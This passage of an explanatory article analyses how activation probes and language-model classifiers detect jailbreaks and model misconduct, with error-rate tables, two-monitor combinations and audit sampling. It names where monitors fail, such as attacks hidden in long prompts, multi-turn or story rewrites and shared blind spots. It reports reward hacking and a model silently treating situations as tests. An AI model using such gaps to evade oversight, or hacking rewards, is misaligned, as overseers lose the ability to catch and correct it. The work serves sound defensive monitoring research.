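| Misses, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
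| Misses, attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses, attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly all the attacks in long prompts because averaging token scores dilutes them. One probe that used the highest token score instead missed none of the attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts because any one of hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens could trigger it.

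The false-alarm rates for security conversations are imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of only 61 conversations. The selected probe's true false-alarm rate on such conversations could be between about 5% and 22%.

The threshold also depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. Kramár and colleagues set it on separate data, giving the FPR on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate, which amounts to maximising TPR − 10·FPR. By the earlier theory, the best test for that goal flags any prompt that is more than ten times as likely to occur among attacks as among ordinary prompts. For the illustrative service, that ratio must average about 100,000 across flagged prompts. An operator looking for such rare attacks would therefore need a much higher threshold, and the table doesn't show how many attacks the probe would still catch there.

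The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor, so it can screen every prompt. The two-stage system that Kramár and colleagues built lets through prompts that the probe scores below one threshold, flags those above a higher threshold, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent about 8% of cases to Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. A version of the system that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower weighted error than Flash.

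Google has used these findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini products. The error rates in the table come from test sets, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes raise false alarms.

### A rate measured on real traffic

Anthropic's figure comes from users' traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores both the user's message and the reply as the model writes it. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second language model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The system then refuses if a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, is high enough.

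Anthropic ran this system as a shadow deployment in December 2025, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. So the system would have refused roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on.

The 0.05% counts correct and mistaken alarms together, so it is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. It is a twentieth of the 1% false-alarm rate at which researchers usually test probes, but still about 60 times the rate the illustrative service needs. At the same flag rate, that service would get 5,000 alarms a day. Only 100 of its 10 million cases are bad, so at least 98% of those alarms would be false. That many mistaken refusals might be tolerable, but investigating every alarm would take a large staff.

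The paper's headline comparison is with the 0.38% refusal rate of Anthropic's first system of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured that rate on 5,000 sampled conversations, so it rests on about 19 extra refusals. It is a percentage of conversations, while the newer figure is a percentage of queries. Cunningham and colleagues also give rates for four more recent systems, which make a fairer comparison.

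| System | Relative computing cost | Share of traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Adding the probe cut compute eightfold, but the refusal rate was slightly higher with the probe than without it. Most of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% must therefore have other causes.

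The last column reports attacks by people Anthropic invited. A serious jailbreak is a method that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The probe system had the lowest rate, but this is weak evidence because it is based on one success. If the probe system were no more robust than the system in the first row, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The results also depend on who attacks. Nobody in the invited programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the system in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

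Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe on its own against about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of conversations in a public dataset, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with the Haiku classifier. An attack also fails if the model's answer isn't harmful enough, so this result doesn't imply a TPR of 98.6%. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. A monitor with a low overall false-alarm rate can therefore have a much higher one for chemists and biologists.

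### Two monitors instead of one

Suppose two monitors each have an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 0.9, and the system raises an alarm only when both do. If their errors are independent given the true class, then

FPR = 0.01 · 0.01 = 0.01% and TPR = 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81

The second monitor removes 99% of the false alarms but only 10% of the true ones. In the illustrative service, this cuts false alarms from 100,000 to 1,000 a day and leaves 81 true alarms.

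Real monitors tend to be wrong about the same cases. Legitimate work on pathogens may look suspicious to a probe and to a language model alike. Let p be the FPR of each monitor and ρ the correlation between their alarms on benign cases. The chance that both flag a benign case is then

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

and the same formula gives the joint TPR, with 0.9 in place of p. The table assumes the same correlation in both classes.

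| Correlation ρ | FPR when both must agree | TPR | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.82 | 10,900 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 0.86 | 50,500 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 produces eleven times as many joint false alarms as independent monitors would. Independent monitors would both flag the same benign case by chance only once in 10,000 benign cases, so even a small group of benign cases that reliably triggers both will outnumber these chance agreements. If both monitors always flag one kind of harmless case that makes up 0.1% of traffic, the joint FPR can't fall below 0.1%, even with a third monitor that has the same weakness.

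Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that a probe complements a language-model classifier well. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than a second language-model classifier's scores did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers. These correlations cover only attacks, so they help predict misses but not false alarms, which depend on how often the monitors agree about benign cases. The probe learned from another classifier's labels, so the two may well share some mistakes on those cases.

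Requiring agreement also discards evidence. A case far above one threshold and just below the other may be more suspicious than a case barely above both, but only the second raises an alarm. Suppose each monitor's scores are Gaussian, with the same spread for normal behaviour and misbehaviour, and the two monitors' scores are independent within each class. An FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90% then imply a separation of 3.61 standard deviations. At an FPR of 0.01%, one monitor alone would catch 46% of misbehaviour, the agreement rule 81%, and a threshold on the sum of the two scores 92%. If the scores instead had a correlation of 0.5 within each class, the sum would catch only 67% at the same FPR.

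Anthropic's weighted sum follows the same logic. Each score estimates the log odds that an exchange is harmful, and equal weights would be best if the two scores were independent evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that equal weights were nearly the best, but they tuned the weights on the test data.

Any combination of two monitors is a single alarm rule applied to everything they read. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that rule can't outperform the likelihood-ratio test on the joint evidence, so adding a second monitor can't remove overlap between misbehaviour and normal behaviour that is present in the conversation.

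### The cases nobody checks

Reviewing a monitor's alarms shows how many are correct, but not how much misbehaviour the monitor misses. If reviewers confirm 80 alarms a day, the monitor could be catching 80 of 81 bad cases or 80 of 3,000, and the alarms would look the same.

To tell these apart, an operator has to check a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 and find nothing wrong. The share of bad cases among all those that raised no alarm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning that sets the size of a calibration set. In traffic of 10 million a day, that is up to about 3,000 missed cases a day.

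| Unflagged cases checked, none bad | Missed cases a day could be as high as | Lowest TPR consistent with 80 confirmed alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 21% |
| 1 million | 30 | 73% |

If the monitor missed 20 cases a day, an audit of 10,000 would have a 2% chance of including any of them. The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad case they see. If they recognise half, the middle column doubles.

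Operators can make audits more efficient by checking the cases most likely to be bad. Suppose reviewers check a random 10,000 of the day's 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases and find nothing. The probe then missed at most about 30 bad cases a day among those 100,000. But the audit leaves out bad cases that the probe scored as ordinary, which are the ones a probe with a blind spot would miss. Operators could use a different monitor to choose the sample, but the audit would then have that monitor's blind spots.

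Testers can also plant known attacks and count how many the monitor catches. This avoids having to search for rare cases, but the measured catch rate depends on which attacks they plant. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one language-model monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A shadow deployment is similarly limited because it never refuses anyone, so it can't show what attackers would try after a refusal.

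### Watching for the model's own misconduct

Some developers now use activations to look for misbehaviour by models as well as users. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal traffic. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a language model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation, and human responders. OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. Long chains like this need sensitive early layers. If each of four automated layers passed on only what it found suspicious, and independently caught 90% of misconduct, together they would catch 66%.

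Misconduct is sometimes common. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on three benchmarks. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score through a shortcut such as copying a remembered solution. Goodfire's probes caught cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning missed. These results come from benchmarks, not a deployment, and the high base rate makes detection far easier than in the illustrative service.

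Anthropic's interpretability team is also working on monitors that read activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards research that could help safety work within 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. One possible method is to translate activations into text. Such translations have been useful in an audit, despite the doubts about what they convey. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their translator to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The translations suggested that in some cases the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the team checked these cases with other methods. An auditor can check a few dozen leads this way, but a monitor that processes millions of descriptions a day needs a threshold and a measured false-alarm rate.

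Text monitors may get worse as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

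AISI, which tests AI models for the UK government, also warns in its December 2026 primer that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. It defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models, some faster than AISI had expected. If this makes language-model reviewers less accurate, layered systems will have to rely more on their probes. These systems may then not match the low false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured, which came from a probe and a language model used together.
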